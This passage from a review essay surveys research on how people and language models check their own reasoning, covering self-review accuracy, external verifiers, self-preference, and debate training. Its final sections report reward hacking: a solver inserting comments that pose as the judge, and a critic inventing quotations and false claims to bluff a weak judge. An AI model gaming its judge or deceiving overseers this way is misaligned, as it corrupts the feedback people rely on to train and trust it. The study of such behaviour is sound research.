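In *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (2018), Dennie van Dolder and Martijn van den Assem studied 1.2 million entries from three guessing competitions with prizes. They found that averaging a large number of guesses from one person was barely better than averaging two guesses from different people.

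A person might do better by trying to make a second guess whose error differs from the first. In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind* (2009), Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig had about a hundred students estimate the dates of historical events. They then told half the students to assume their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, work out whether it was too early or too late, and use that to make a new estimate. The others simply estimated again.

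The new estimate can be less accurate than the old one and still improve the average. If an event took place in 1800 and someone guesses 1760 and then 1850, the second guess is worse, but the average is only five years out. Averaging reduced error by about 4% for students who had assumed they were wrong and by almost nothing for those who had just guessed again. Averaging with another student's guess would have helped nearly twice as much as the special instruction did. These percentages aren't directly comparable with Vul and Pashler's fractions, which use a different measure of error.

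Chris White and John Antonakis (2013) reanalysed Herzog and Hertwig's data with other measures and questioned whether telling people to assume their first answer was wrong worked better than asking them to guess again. Herzog and Hertwig defended their method in a reply. Even if their original figures are right, assuming that one is wrong recovers only part of the benefit of asking someone else, and the questions were ones where most people have no attachment to their first answer.

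### Opponents who play a part

Mill wanted objections to come from people who believe them, though he was willing to settle for a devil's advocate. Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared the two in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001). Some groups had a member who sincerely disagreed with the rest, while others had a member assigned to argue the same position. The researchers tried three versions of the assigned role, which differed in what the group knew about the advocate's real opinion. Groups with a sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions than groups with any version of the devil's advocate. In related work, Nemeth and her colleagues found that an assigned advocate can lead people to think of more reasons for the view they already hold.

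One explanation is that people feel no need to answer an objection its speaker does not believe. They can reply politely and feel they have considered the other side. Someone playing devil's advocate against themselves is in a similar position, because they know the objector is not serious. But the experiment did not test anyone arguing with themselves, and it measured the ideas people produced rather than whether their conclusions were true.

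Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey reached a similar result in *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (2002), which studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three. When all three members favour the same option, they tend to look for information that supports it. Including someone who really preferred another option reduced this tendency more than appointing a devil's advocate did.

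Still, a devil's advocate may be better than no critic at all. Charles Schwenk combined the results of earlier experiments in a 1990 review and found that people made better decisions with a devil's advocate than with an expert's recommendation alone. The evidence supports preferring a sincere dissenter to an assigned one, but it doesn't support giving up on assigned critics when no sincere dissenter is available.

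### Debaters who convince themselves

Competitive debaters practise arguing for sides they did not choose, so they ought to be unusually good at arguing against their own views. *Self-Persuasion* (2022), by Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele, studies debaters at international competitions. The organisers assign each team at random to support or oppose a motion, so any systematic difference between the two sides' beliefs afterwards must come from the assignment.

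After preparing their speeches, highly practised debaters were more likely to believe factual claims that favoured their side, and more confident that their side had the better case. The effect was smaller than in earlier laboratory experiments, and a small shift in belief need not stop anyone from recognising a decisive argument. But the effect persisted when the reward for accurate answers was ten times larger, and after the debate, in which they listened to skilled opponents for much of an hour.

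Debaters move towards whichever side they are assigned, so self-persuasion would pull a reasoner who argues against their own view away from it. This doesn't necessarily help the reasoner judge the view. If they become less sure of it, the change may reflect the strength of the objections or just the effort of making them, and they can't easily tell which.

A more specific exercise can reduce people's bias towards their own side. In *Creating Convergence* (1997), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and Samuel Issacharoff had pairs of students negotiate a settlement in a real accident case. One student in each pair represented the injured motorcyclist and the other the defendant, and each tended to expect a judge to favour their own side. Without help, 35% of pairs failed to settle. When the experimenters first told students about this bias and asked them to list the weaknesses in their own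 case, only 4% failed. Each weakness the students found gave them an immediate reason to accept a less favourable offer.

### Finding, weighing and wanting

People seem to find it easier to judge an objection than to think of one, at least on problems with a clear answer. When Trouche, Sander and Mercier posed the Linda puzzle, only 19 of 215 people (9%) found the argument for the right answer unaided. Of the 166 who made the usual mistake, 62 (37%) could give that argument correctly after reading it once. People were about four times as likely to accept the argument when they read it as to think of it themselves, though it requires no knowledge beyond what the puzzle states.

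The effect of wanting to find objections is harder to isolate. When Lord and colleagues told people to be fair, they presumably tried, but it helped little, while a specific question did help. This suggests that many reasoners lack a method more than they lack goodwill. The experiment with disguised arguments suggests the opposite, because people learned no new method yet found faults they had missed minutes earlier. But the disguise made participants believe both that a stranger had written the argument and that they themselves had given a different answer. The second belief may explain most of the effect, since Trouche and colleagues note that people judge even a stranger's argument leniently if they agree with its conclusion.

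If people look closely at an argument because they disagree with its conclusion, a lone reasoner should start by supposing that another answer is right, much as Herzog and Hertwig told their students to do. The reasoner can then search for objections even without wanting to find any. This method can't supply a fact they never learned or remove a bias that affects every guess they make.

When people have no stake in the answer, the hardest part of checking their own argument is probably finding the objections. A stake also makes it difficult to weigh them. Capable opponents presented the debaters with objections throughout the debate, but the debaters went on believing what they had prepared to argue.

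## How well language models check their own answers

A language model has no reputation to protect, and researchers can show it its own answer as often as they like, with or without telling it who wrote the answer. This makes self-checking easier to study in models than in people. The usual test has three steps:

1. The model answers a question.
2. The researcher shows it the question and its answer again and asks for a review, without adding any new information. Some researchers ask for a written critique first.
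3. The model keeps its answer or replaces it. The researcher compares both versions with a reference answer that the model never sees.

### How a review can lower accuracy

A review can repair a wrong answer, but it can also spoil a right one. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted both for 29 models with publicly available weights. One of them, Llama-3.1-70B, answered 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages:

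| | Right after review | Wrong after review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 2,762 | 159 | 2,921 |
| Wrong at first | 122 | 227 | 349 |
| Total | 2,884 | 386 | 3,270 |

The model repaired 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 5.4% of its right ones. Its accuracy still fell, from 89.3% to 88.2%, because it had about eight times as many right answers to spoil as wrong ones to repair. In general, if a fraction *a* of the first answers are right, and the review repairs a fraction *r* of the wrong ones and spoils a fraction *h* of the right ones, accuracy changes by

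(1 − *a*)*r* − *ah*.

The change is zero when *a* = *r*/(*r* + *h*), which is 86.5% here. A model with the same two rates that started at 80% would gain about 2.6 percentage points. The higher a model's starting accuracy, the larger *r* must be relative to *h* for review to improve it.

Repeating the review does not remove this limit. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, show that if *r* and *h* stay the same in every round, accuracy moves towards *r*/(*r* + *h*) wherever it starts. With the rates in the table, each round would close about 40% of the remaining gap. Llama-3.1-70B would fall towards 86.5%, and a model that started at 60% would rise towards it. Yang and colleagues tested several models over five rounds, and accuracy stayed close to the predicted curve.

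If a perfect checker kept every right answer from being changed, *h* would be zero and the limit would be 100%. This assumes that the model has some chance of correcting every wrong answer, because more reviews won't help with a question it can never answer correctly.

### Early failures and the external verifier

Several early papers reported that models improved by criticising themselves. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Jie Huang and colleagues pointed out that some of these experiments had used the reference answers to decide when to stop, so the model revised an answer only if it was wrong. This makes *h* zero by design. Without the reference answers, GPT-4's accuracy on grade-school word problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89% after two.

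In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks* (2024), Kaya Stechly, Karthik Valmeekam and Subbarao Kambhampati tested GPT-4 on arithmetic puzzles, graph-colouring problems and block-stacking planning problems. On most of these, GPT-4 solved fewer problems when it criticised its own answers, but many more when a separate program checked them.

Other researchers had expected self-criticism to work because a map colouring, like a factorisation, is easier to check than to find. Stechly and colleagues replied that this is true for algorithms, but that a language model may not be running one. If the model produces both the solution and the check by recalling similar text, there is no reason to expect it to be better at checking.

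Their remedy was a sound external verifier, a program that accepts an answer only if it is correct. The model proposes an answer, the program checks it, and the model tries again until the program accepts or time runs out. Kambhampati and colleagues developed this into a general design called LLM-Modulo. Any answer the program accepts meets the formal requirements, however unreliable the model is. The content of the feedback mattered little. GPT-4 did nearly as well when the program just told it to try again, so the program helped mainly by rejecting wrong answers.

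This supports having an independent check rather than an opponent, since the program isn't rewarded for rejecting an answer. The argument applies only where somebody can write down exactly what a correct answer is, which nobody can do for most medical or political questions.

### Where a second look now helps

Newer models do better on the kind of problem that GPT-4 failed to check. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested models on satisfiability problems. Each problem lists conditions on a set of true-or-false variables, and the model has to find values that meet all of them. A proposed solution is easy to check. After one review, accuracy rose from 35% to 65% for Mistral Large, from 76% to 94% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 97% to 100% for Gemini 3 Pro. Claude Haiku corrected about three-quarters of its wrong answers and did not change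 any right answers to wrong ones. These models seem able to take advantage of an easy check.

Gains on other tasks are harder to interpret. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems, a review raised DeepSeek V3.1's accuracy from 13.5% to 20%. Out of every 200 questions, the model first got 27 right, then changed 17 of those to wrong answers and corrected 30 others. If it could recognise a right answer, it would not have changed most of those it had, so the review looks more like a second attempt than a check. Stav and colleagues did not compare reviewing with answering again, so some of the gains in their study may come from the extra computation.

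Two language models also rated groups of reasoning tasks by how easily one can verify an answer. Across the groups, this rating correlated at 0.65 with the average gain from a review. Models gained little or even lost accuracy on tasks that called for neither verification nor much reasoning, such as recommending films. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku's score fell after review. It replaced its clue in about 99% of turns, a sign that it wasn't telling good clues from bad.

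Zhang's results are less encouraging. Reviewing their own answers made models less accurate in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task, including 20 of 28 on the questions about short passages. Some gains elsewhere were large, such as Llama-3.1-8B's rise from 17.4% to 43% on grade-school arithmetic, but Meta has reported about 84% for this model on the same test. Its first answers were probably cut short or written without intermediate steps, so the review may mainly have given it another chance to calculate.

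The wording of the request also matters. Zhang tried five instructions on 11 models, and on average each lowered accuracy on the yes-or-no questions. A neutral request lowered it the least, while pressing the model to change its answer made more right answers wrong than it corrected wrong ones.

Reviews help in some cases and hurt in others, so Zhang trained small programs, called gates, to select which answers to review based on features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on the yes-or-no questions, reviewing every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, but reviewing only the answers the gate selected raised accuracy to 86%. Another model would have gained 28 points on questions about cause and effect by reviewing every answer, but it gained nothing because its gate blocked the reviews. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because the surviving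 records do not show that every gate was tested on questions it had not been tuned on.

The gates learned from reference answers. More generally, whether to trust a model's reviews depends on *r* and *h*, which can be measured only on questions with known answers. A model working alone can count how often it changes its answer, but not how often it is right to do so.

### The same error in someone else's text

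A model may fail to correct an error because it lacks the knowledge to recognise it, or because it doesn't use knowledge it has. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these explanations by planting the same error in two places, a method much like the disguised arguments that Trouche and colleagues used with people. In one version, a wrong answer, such as "the answer is 3" to "what is 1 + 1?", appeared at the start of the model's own reply, and the model continued from there. In the other, it appeared in the user's message. If the model corrects only the user's error, a lack of knowledge can't explain why it left the same error in its own reply.

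To calculate a model's blind spot, Tsui divides its success rate at correcting errors in its own reply by its success rate at correcting errors in the user's message, then subtracts the result from 1. For example, a model that corrects 60% of the user's errors but only 21% of its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average was 64.5% for 14 open models that had no special training in long reasoning. The errors ranged from simple slips to faulty steps in long solutions.

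The blind spot seems to come from training. Tsui counted words such as "wait" and "however" in the example conversations that developers use to train models. In ordinary collections, the typical example contained none of them, because people write and reward polished answers. In two large collections of text from reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 in one and 170 in the other. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of these collections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Adding "Wait" after the planted error, without any training, reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot to begin with.

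The 64.5% figure measures only how often models correct planted errors without being asked to review anything. When Tsui showed models real errors they had made, placed in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Changing the apparent author therefore helps models catch at least some real errors, but not many. The models may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, in which case a separate copy of the same model would miss them too.

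*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that models can sometimes recover from errors in their own reasoning. The researchers let each model begin a solution, had another model introduce a mistake, and let the first model continue. In one problem, overtime pay was 1.2 times the normal rate, but the altered working used 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B continued with the wrong figure for a sentence, then wrote that the rate in the problem was 1.2 and started again from there.

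Most models recovered much less often than this example suggests. Llama 3.3 solved 96% of grade-school problems without a planted mistake and 43% with one. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 dropped only from 96% to 89%. Another reasoning model, QwQ, recovered far more often when the altered working was its own (66%) than when another model had written it (24%). This is the opposite of a blind spot for its own mistakes, and may be because QwQ's self-checking depends on reading text in its own style. Silver and colleagues warn that planted mistakes may be easier to notice than natural ones, and in this example the question still contained the correct overtime rate.

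*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) points out that existing remedies work without a formal account of why writing an error makes a model less likely to notice it.

### Checks by the same model and by others

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems, including Sudoku, mathematics, science and general knowledge. All the solutions came from these models, and each model judged its own, those of related models in the same developer's series, and those of models from other series.

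Lu and colleagues measure how useful a checker is by imagining someone who keeps asking for new solutions until the checker accepts one. The gain is the share of accepted solutions that are right minus the share of all solutions that are right. Suppose 60 of 100 solutions are right and the checker accepts 90% of those, or 54. If it also accepts 60% of the 40 wrong ones, or 24, then 54/(54 + 24) = 69% of the accepted solutions are right, a gain of 9 points. If it accepts only 30% of the wrong ones, the gain is 22 points. A checker that accepts everything has a gain of zero, even if most of the solutions are right.

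Models gained least from checking their own answers, somewhat more from checks by related models, and most from checks by unrelated ones. Better solvers were more likely to accept their own wrong answers. Different models accepted each other's mistakes more often when their solutions were more alike. This is what one would expect if the value of a check depends on how independent the checker's errors are from the solver's.

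Part of the difference may have other causes. Many of the unrelated models that a strong model judges are weaker than it is, so their mistakes may be easier to spot. Strong models may also find few errors in their own work because they have already checked it. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% by DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% by the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. When a model has already checked its solution, an extra review is a second self-check and offers less than the first.

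Checks helped most with logic and mathematics and least with factual recall, where a model needs the same knowledge to check an answer as to give it.

### Do models favour their own work?

A model might also accept its own answers because it is biased towards them. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng had language models write and rate summaries of news articles. The models tended to rate their own summaries above others that human readers judged equally good. Training that made a model better at recognising its own writing also made it favour that writing more, which suggests that recognition contributes to the bias.

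It is hard to show that a model is biased toward its own summaries, because it may prefer them for good reasons. Suppose a model compares its own answer with another in 100 pairs. Exactly one answer in each pair is right, and in 80 pairs it is the model's own. A perfect judge would pick the model's answer 80 times. If the model picks its own answer 90 times, it looks extremely biased, but at most the 10 extra choices need explaining.

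*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) tested whether language models prefer their own answers because those answers are better, using mathematics, factual questions and code, where answers can be checked. Stronger models preferred their own answers more often, and most of the time those answers were better. But when their own answers were worse, strong models were especially likely to prefer them anyway. Reasoning at length before judging reduced this tendency.

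So a strong model's preference for its own work is reasonable on average but least reliable when the work is wrong, which is when a check matters. Shared mistakes may explain even these cases without partiality, since a model will accept a mistake it would also make, whoever made it. Lu and colleagues' finding about similar models fits this explanation, because the pattern appeared between models from different series, where neither was judging its own work. Hiding the author's name would reduce partiality but would not correct a shared mistake.

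### Training a model to judge its answers

Most of these studies tested models that nobody had trained specifically to review their answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, did train for it, using three small Qwen2.5 models and mathematics problems with known answers:

1. The model writes eight solutions to each problem.
2. A simple program compares each final answer with the reference answer and labels the solution right or wrong.
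3. The researchers drop unusable solutions and choose equal numbers of right and wrong ones, so the model can't succeed by always giving the same verdict.
4. The model reads each chosen solution and judges whether it is right.
5. It earns a reward when its judgment matches the label. Solving the problem earns nothing.

Chen and colleagues compared training models to judge solutions with ordinary training, which rewards right answers. Ordinary training made the models better at solving problems but not much better at judging their own solutions. Training them to judge also made them better at solving problems. Average accuracy on six tests was about the same after either kind of training (38.4% and 38.9% for the largest model), but the model trained to judge used only about a quarter as much text. The smallest model also became better at judging another model's solutions, with accuracy rising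 from 46% to 62%.

The largest of these models has 7 billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems, and the results were uneven. On one competition, the largest model scored 11.7% after learning to judge solutions and 18.1% after ordinary training. Still, developers can at least partly correct poor self-checking through training. The training requires reference answers, but the trained model can then judge new solutions without them.

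### Checking the criticisms

Reference answers are of little use for proofs, because a proof can reach a true conclusion through a faulty step. The developers of *DeepSeekMath-V2* therefore trained a verifier to read proofs:

1. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A complete proof scored 1, a broadly sound one with small errors or gaps scored 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one scored 0.
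2. They trained the verifier to list a proof's flaws and then score it. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the mathematicians'.
3. This left a loophole. The verifier could give a bad proof the low score it deserved while listing flaws that did not exist, and still earn the full reward.
4. The mathematicians therefore also scored the verifier's written criticisms. The developers used these scores to train a meta-verifier, which judges whether the listed flaws are real and justify the score.
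5. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. Inventing flaws no longer paid, even if the overall score was right.

The average quality of the criticisms, as scored by the meta-verifier itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The verifier's scores for the proofs stayed as accurate as before.

The developers then trained a proof-writing model to assess its own work. It wrote a proof followed by a critique in the verifier's format, and its reward was weighted 76% on the proof and 24% on the critique. The critique received full marks only if its score agreed with the verifier's and its criticisms were valid. If the proof was worthless, the model received nothing for rating it perfect but up to 0.24 for accurately describing its flaws. If the proof was worth 0.5, the model received at most 0.5 for rating it perfect and up to 0.62 for identifying the faults. The model could get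 the highest reward by finding and fixing the faults before submitting.

The verifier in this scheme is not rewarded for making a proof fail, so it is a trained examiner rather than an opponent. The next section considers critics that share the answerer's weights and are rewarded for opposing it.

For the hardest problems, the finished model worked without outside help. It wrote 64 proofs, critiqued each one 64 times and rewrote the most promising. It repeated this up to 16 times, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 critiques. Mathematicians who graded the results found it had fully solved 5 of the 6 problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human participant. When it failed to solve a problem fully, it usually identified real flaws in its own proofs.

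### Where the outside labels enter

Once trained, DeepSeekMath-V2 is a clear case of a single reasoner checking its own work, with no new evidence about the problem and no criticism from anyone else. But it learned what counts as a flaw from mathematicians, who scored proofs and then criticisms. Chen and colleagues' models learned in much the same way from reference answers. This training does not disqualify the self-check, since a person taught to referee by a good teacher can also work alone afterwards, though neither system shows a reasoner becoming a reliable judge by its own efforts.

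The last two rounds of DeepSeekMath-V2's training come closer to that. Mathematicians scored no new proofs, and the system labelled them itself:

- The verifier examined each new proof many times.
- Whenever it reported a flaw, several runs of the meta-verification step voted on whether the flaw was real.
- If enough critiques that gave the lowest score survived this vote, the proof received that score.
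- If no critique reported a flaw that survived, the proof received a 1.
- The developers set the remaining proofs aside.

Labelling proofs this way relies on judging a criticism being easier than thinking of one, as experiments with people also suggest. Repeated checks help with flaws that the verifier sometimes detects. If each check has an independent 10% chance of catching a flaw, 64 checks will all miss it only about 0.1% of the time. But if the verifier never detects a certain kind of flaw, a proof with that flaw will pass however many times the verifier checks it. The system then labels the proof as correct, and the next verifier is trained on that label.

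DeepSeekMath-V2's developers report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgment in quality checks. Labeling mistakes are therefore less likely to have been common, but the evidence for this again came from human experts, not from the model itself.

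## Whether a copy of the same model can serve as an opponent

DeepSeekMath-V2's training rewarded the verifier for scoring proofs accurately, whether the score was high or low. A developer can instead reward a second copy of a model for making a judge reject the first copy's answers. This gives the second copy an incentive to oppose the first, but no new knowledge. Both copies learned from the same text, so they are likely to make many of the same mistakes.

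The value of *s* depends on the question. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can give different answers to the same question. Suppose it answers one question correctly 60% of the time, but gives the same wrong answer to another 98% of the time. A copy will often disagree with a mistake on the first question, but hardly ever on the second. Copies can therefore catch each other's occasional mistakes, much as people improve on a first guess by guessing again, but they are unlikely to catch a mistake the model makes consistently.

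### How often different models make the same mistake

An obvious remedy is to use a different company's model as the opponent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how much independence this would provide. Two good models agree on most questions because both are right, so they looked only at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two models chose the same wrong answer.

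In one set of results covering 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Wrong answers picked at random would have matched a third of the time. In a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) used a different measure and, according to Kim and colleagues, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

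These percentages are not values of *s*, because they leave out the questions that only one of the two models gets wrong. If a second model fails on half of the questions the first gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer on 60% of those, it shares 30% of the first model's errors. If the first model makes 20 errors and the second catches 80% of the errors it doesn't share, 8.8 errors would remain, compared with 13.6 if it shared 60% of the errors. A different model can be a much better checker than a copy, even if it is far from independent.

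Some of the agreement may come from the test rather than the models. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. On a few of them, all or nearly all the models chose the same answer, and the paper attributes this kind of agreement to flaws in the test.

Shared mistakes also limit majority voting. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports that the models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. Argument might identify the right answers that voting missed, if a model that had the right answer could show the others, or a judge, why it was right.

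### What a model picks up from its judge

In debate training, both copies learn from a separate judge's verdicts, so the judge's mistakes matter as well. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied what a model learns from a judge when there is no opponent. They trained two small models to answer factual questions or reply "I don't know". The models earned 1 for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for "I don't know".

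One of their judges accepted only answers it rated above 98% likely to be correct, and it often rated answers about states that no longer exist below that. For example, it gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being the capital of the Roman Republic. Of the 750 training questions, Llama-3.1-8B could correctly answer twelve about capitals of former states, and the judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, the model declined to answer 98% of the questions about such capitals that it had answered correctly before, although none of these questions had appeared in training. It had retained most of the answers, since it named the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know".

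To test whether the twelve verdicts were responsible, Yue and Vance took a grader that accepted as many answers as the answer key and changed only those verdicts by hand. The model refused 5% of the capitals when all twelve were accepted and 90% when all twelve were rejected. A grader's information about individual answers hardly carried over to new questions. Even training with the answer key corrected only about one answer in a hundred.

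A jury of five judges still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve right answers, because the judges shared the same doubt. Adding a critic might not fix this either. If the judge already distrusts a kind of answer, a critic rewarded for getting answers rejected could exploit that distrust instead of correcting it.

A majority vote among the model's own answers was the best alternative to an outside grader. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each question before training. They rewarded the majority answer if at least 20 samples agreed, and only "I don't know" if fewer did. On average, this came within 0.2 points of training with the answer key on a 100-point scale, and the models declined to answer only about one in ten questions about capitals. This is good evidence that a model can learn from its own answers when to say it doesn't know. But the method rewards a mistake whenever at least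 20 samples repeat it. For one overconfident model, it did 3.4 points worse than the answer key, and the researchers needed some labelled questions to see that this model required a stricter threshold.

### Copies that discuss without opposing each other

Researchers first tried to get better answers from copies of a model by having them discuss a question. Yilun Du and colleagues popularised the method in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023). Several copies answer separately, read one another's answers and then answer again. After a few rounds, they choose the final answer by vote. No copy wins or loses, so despite its name the method is a discussion, not a debate in the sense of Irving and colleagues.

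Such a group has two possible advantages over a single answer: the vote and the discussion. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated them by comparing five copies that discussed the question with five that only voted. Averaged over seven tests, accuracy was:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Two rounds of discussion, then a vote | 73.8% | 69.3% |
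| Five rounds of discussion, then a vote | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |

In tests of self-correction published the same year as Du's method, Jie Huang and colleagues had also found that discussion did no better than voting when both used the same number of answers.

Choi and colleagues explain the result with a simple model of what a copy does when it reads other answers:

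1. Each copy gives a weight to every possible answer. The probability that it states an answer is that answer's share of the total weight.
2. The copy reads the group's answers, including its own, and adds 1 to the weight of an answer each time the answer appears.
3. It answers again using the new weights.

If five copies each start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, each has a 60% chance of being right. Each copy then adds 1 to an answer's weight for every copy that gave it. If all five answer correctly, the weights become 8 and 2, and each copy's chance of being right rises to 80%. If all five are wrong, the weights become 3 and 7, and the chance falls to 30%. On average, three of the five answers are right, which gives weights of 6 and 4, or 60% again. A particular group can become more or less accurate, but the expected chance of being right doesn't change. Mathematicians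 call a quantity that behaves this way a martingale.

Voting does better because the copies' answers are collected while they are still independent, before any discussion. If five copies answer separately and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 68% of the time. If they discuss the question until they all agree, and their expected accuracy does not change, a final vote is right only 60% of the time.

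The proof assumes that the answers a copy reads are, on average, as likely to be right as its own, which is natural for copies of one model. It also assumes that a copy counts answers without weighing the reasons for them. This rules out changing minds through better reasons, which is the main thing argument is supposed to do. In the puzzle about Linda, people who read the right argument often changed their minds, while those who were already right were hardly ever persuaded by a wrong one. If language models responded to reasons in the same way, discussion would raise their expected accuracy.

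In experiments by Choi and colleagues, the copies' average accuracy before the vote stayed nearly flat from one round of discussion to the next, but this pattern did not hold everywhere. On arithmetic, Qwen scored 81% with a single answer, 99% with a vote and only 67% after five rounds of discussion, which suggests that discussion led the copies to abandon right answers. When the copies were given different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, two rounds of discussion slightly beat voting on medical questions (84% against 82%) but did much worse than voting on grade-school mathematics.

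The researchers also tried an artificial version in which a copy that had reached the right answer could no longer abandon it. Qwen's average accuracy rose to between 82% and 84%. This version requires an answer key, but it shows how much the copies would gain from a procedure that favoured right answers over wrong ones. In debate training, a judge who hears both sides is supposed to favour the right answers.

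### One model in both roles

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was an early success, achieving the result in its title after earlier attempts at training debaters had failed to do so. The experimenters assigned each debater an answer to a reading-comprehension question to argue for, and half of the assigned answers were wrong. This setup tests whether a judge can choose between two given answers, but not whether the training teaches a model to give better answers, which was the original purpose of debate.

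Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested that directly. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a model tries many answers, another model judges them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model may learn to exploit the judge's systematic errors instead of getting better at the task, which is called judge hacking.

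The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, used competition mathematics problems whose answers they knew. They trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stayed fixed. It could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The trained model began slightly below that level and soon overtook the judge. Each debate went as follows:

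1. In the role of solver, the model reasons in private and then writes a solution that the others can see.
2. In the role of critic, the same model reads the problem and the visible solution but not the solver's private reasoning. It then writes a critique of limited length.
3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether the solver's final answer is right. It does this eight times.
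4. The solver's reward is the fraction *r* of the eight verdicts in its favour. The critic's reward is 1 − *r*. If six verdicts favour the solver, it earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25.
5. The model's weights change to make well-rewarded solutions and well-rewarded critiques more likely.

In the comparison case, the judge saw the solution without a critique. Kenton and colleagues also trained a model using the true answers instead of the judge, to estimate the best result they could hope for. In the other two cases, they used the true answers only to measure progress.

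On problems outside the training set, the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% when it was trained with debate, 72.6% with a judge but no critic, and 77.3% with the true answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers, but that was a gain of only about two percentage points.

After accuracy peaked, the solver trained without a critic kept earning higher rewards while its accuracy fell. It had learned to insert comments into its solutions, posing as the judge or a critic. Such comments appeared in about 90% of solutions when training was 30% complete and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability matters more than the two-point difference because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy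 has peaked.

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares its verdicts with the truth. A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. Accuracy would be misleading because a judge that accepts every solution is right 75% of the time if 75% of them are correct. The coefficient fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one.

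The size of the effect is uncertain. The debate runs used a learning rate four times lower, to keep the training of two roles stable, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. Slower learning could itself delay judge hacking. It probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because the solver had apparently stopped improving after about 40% of the training and did not decline as the comparison model did. The comparison also rests on only three runs without a critic and four with one. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they warn that this estimate is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

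### What the critic learned to do

Early in training the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did, even when told to confirm correct solutions and never to mislead the judge. Critics given these instructions ended up behaving like critics told to attack, because both earned the same reward. Some of their objections identified steps that the solver had skipped. Others were quibbles about the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real, and the judge seldom accepted these in a majority of its eight verdicts.

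The critic behaved worse when the judge was weaker. Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning privately and limited its reply to fewer than fifty words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. The critic then relied mainly on bluffs, which often fooled the judge. It invented quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question, and used bold type and capital letters for emphasis.

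An extra round in which the solver could reply made the weakened judge more reliable, bringing its accuracy close to that of the normal judge after a single critique. The solver's replies also contained capitals and accusations, but the judge returned to the mathematical details. The extra round did not help the normal judge, presumably because a single critique had already kept its verdicts stable. This fits Milgrom and Roberts' conclusion that opposition helps most when the decision-maker is naive.

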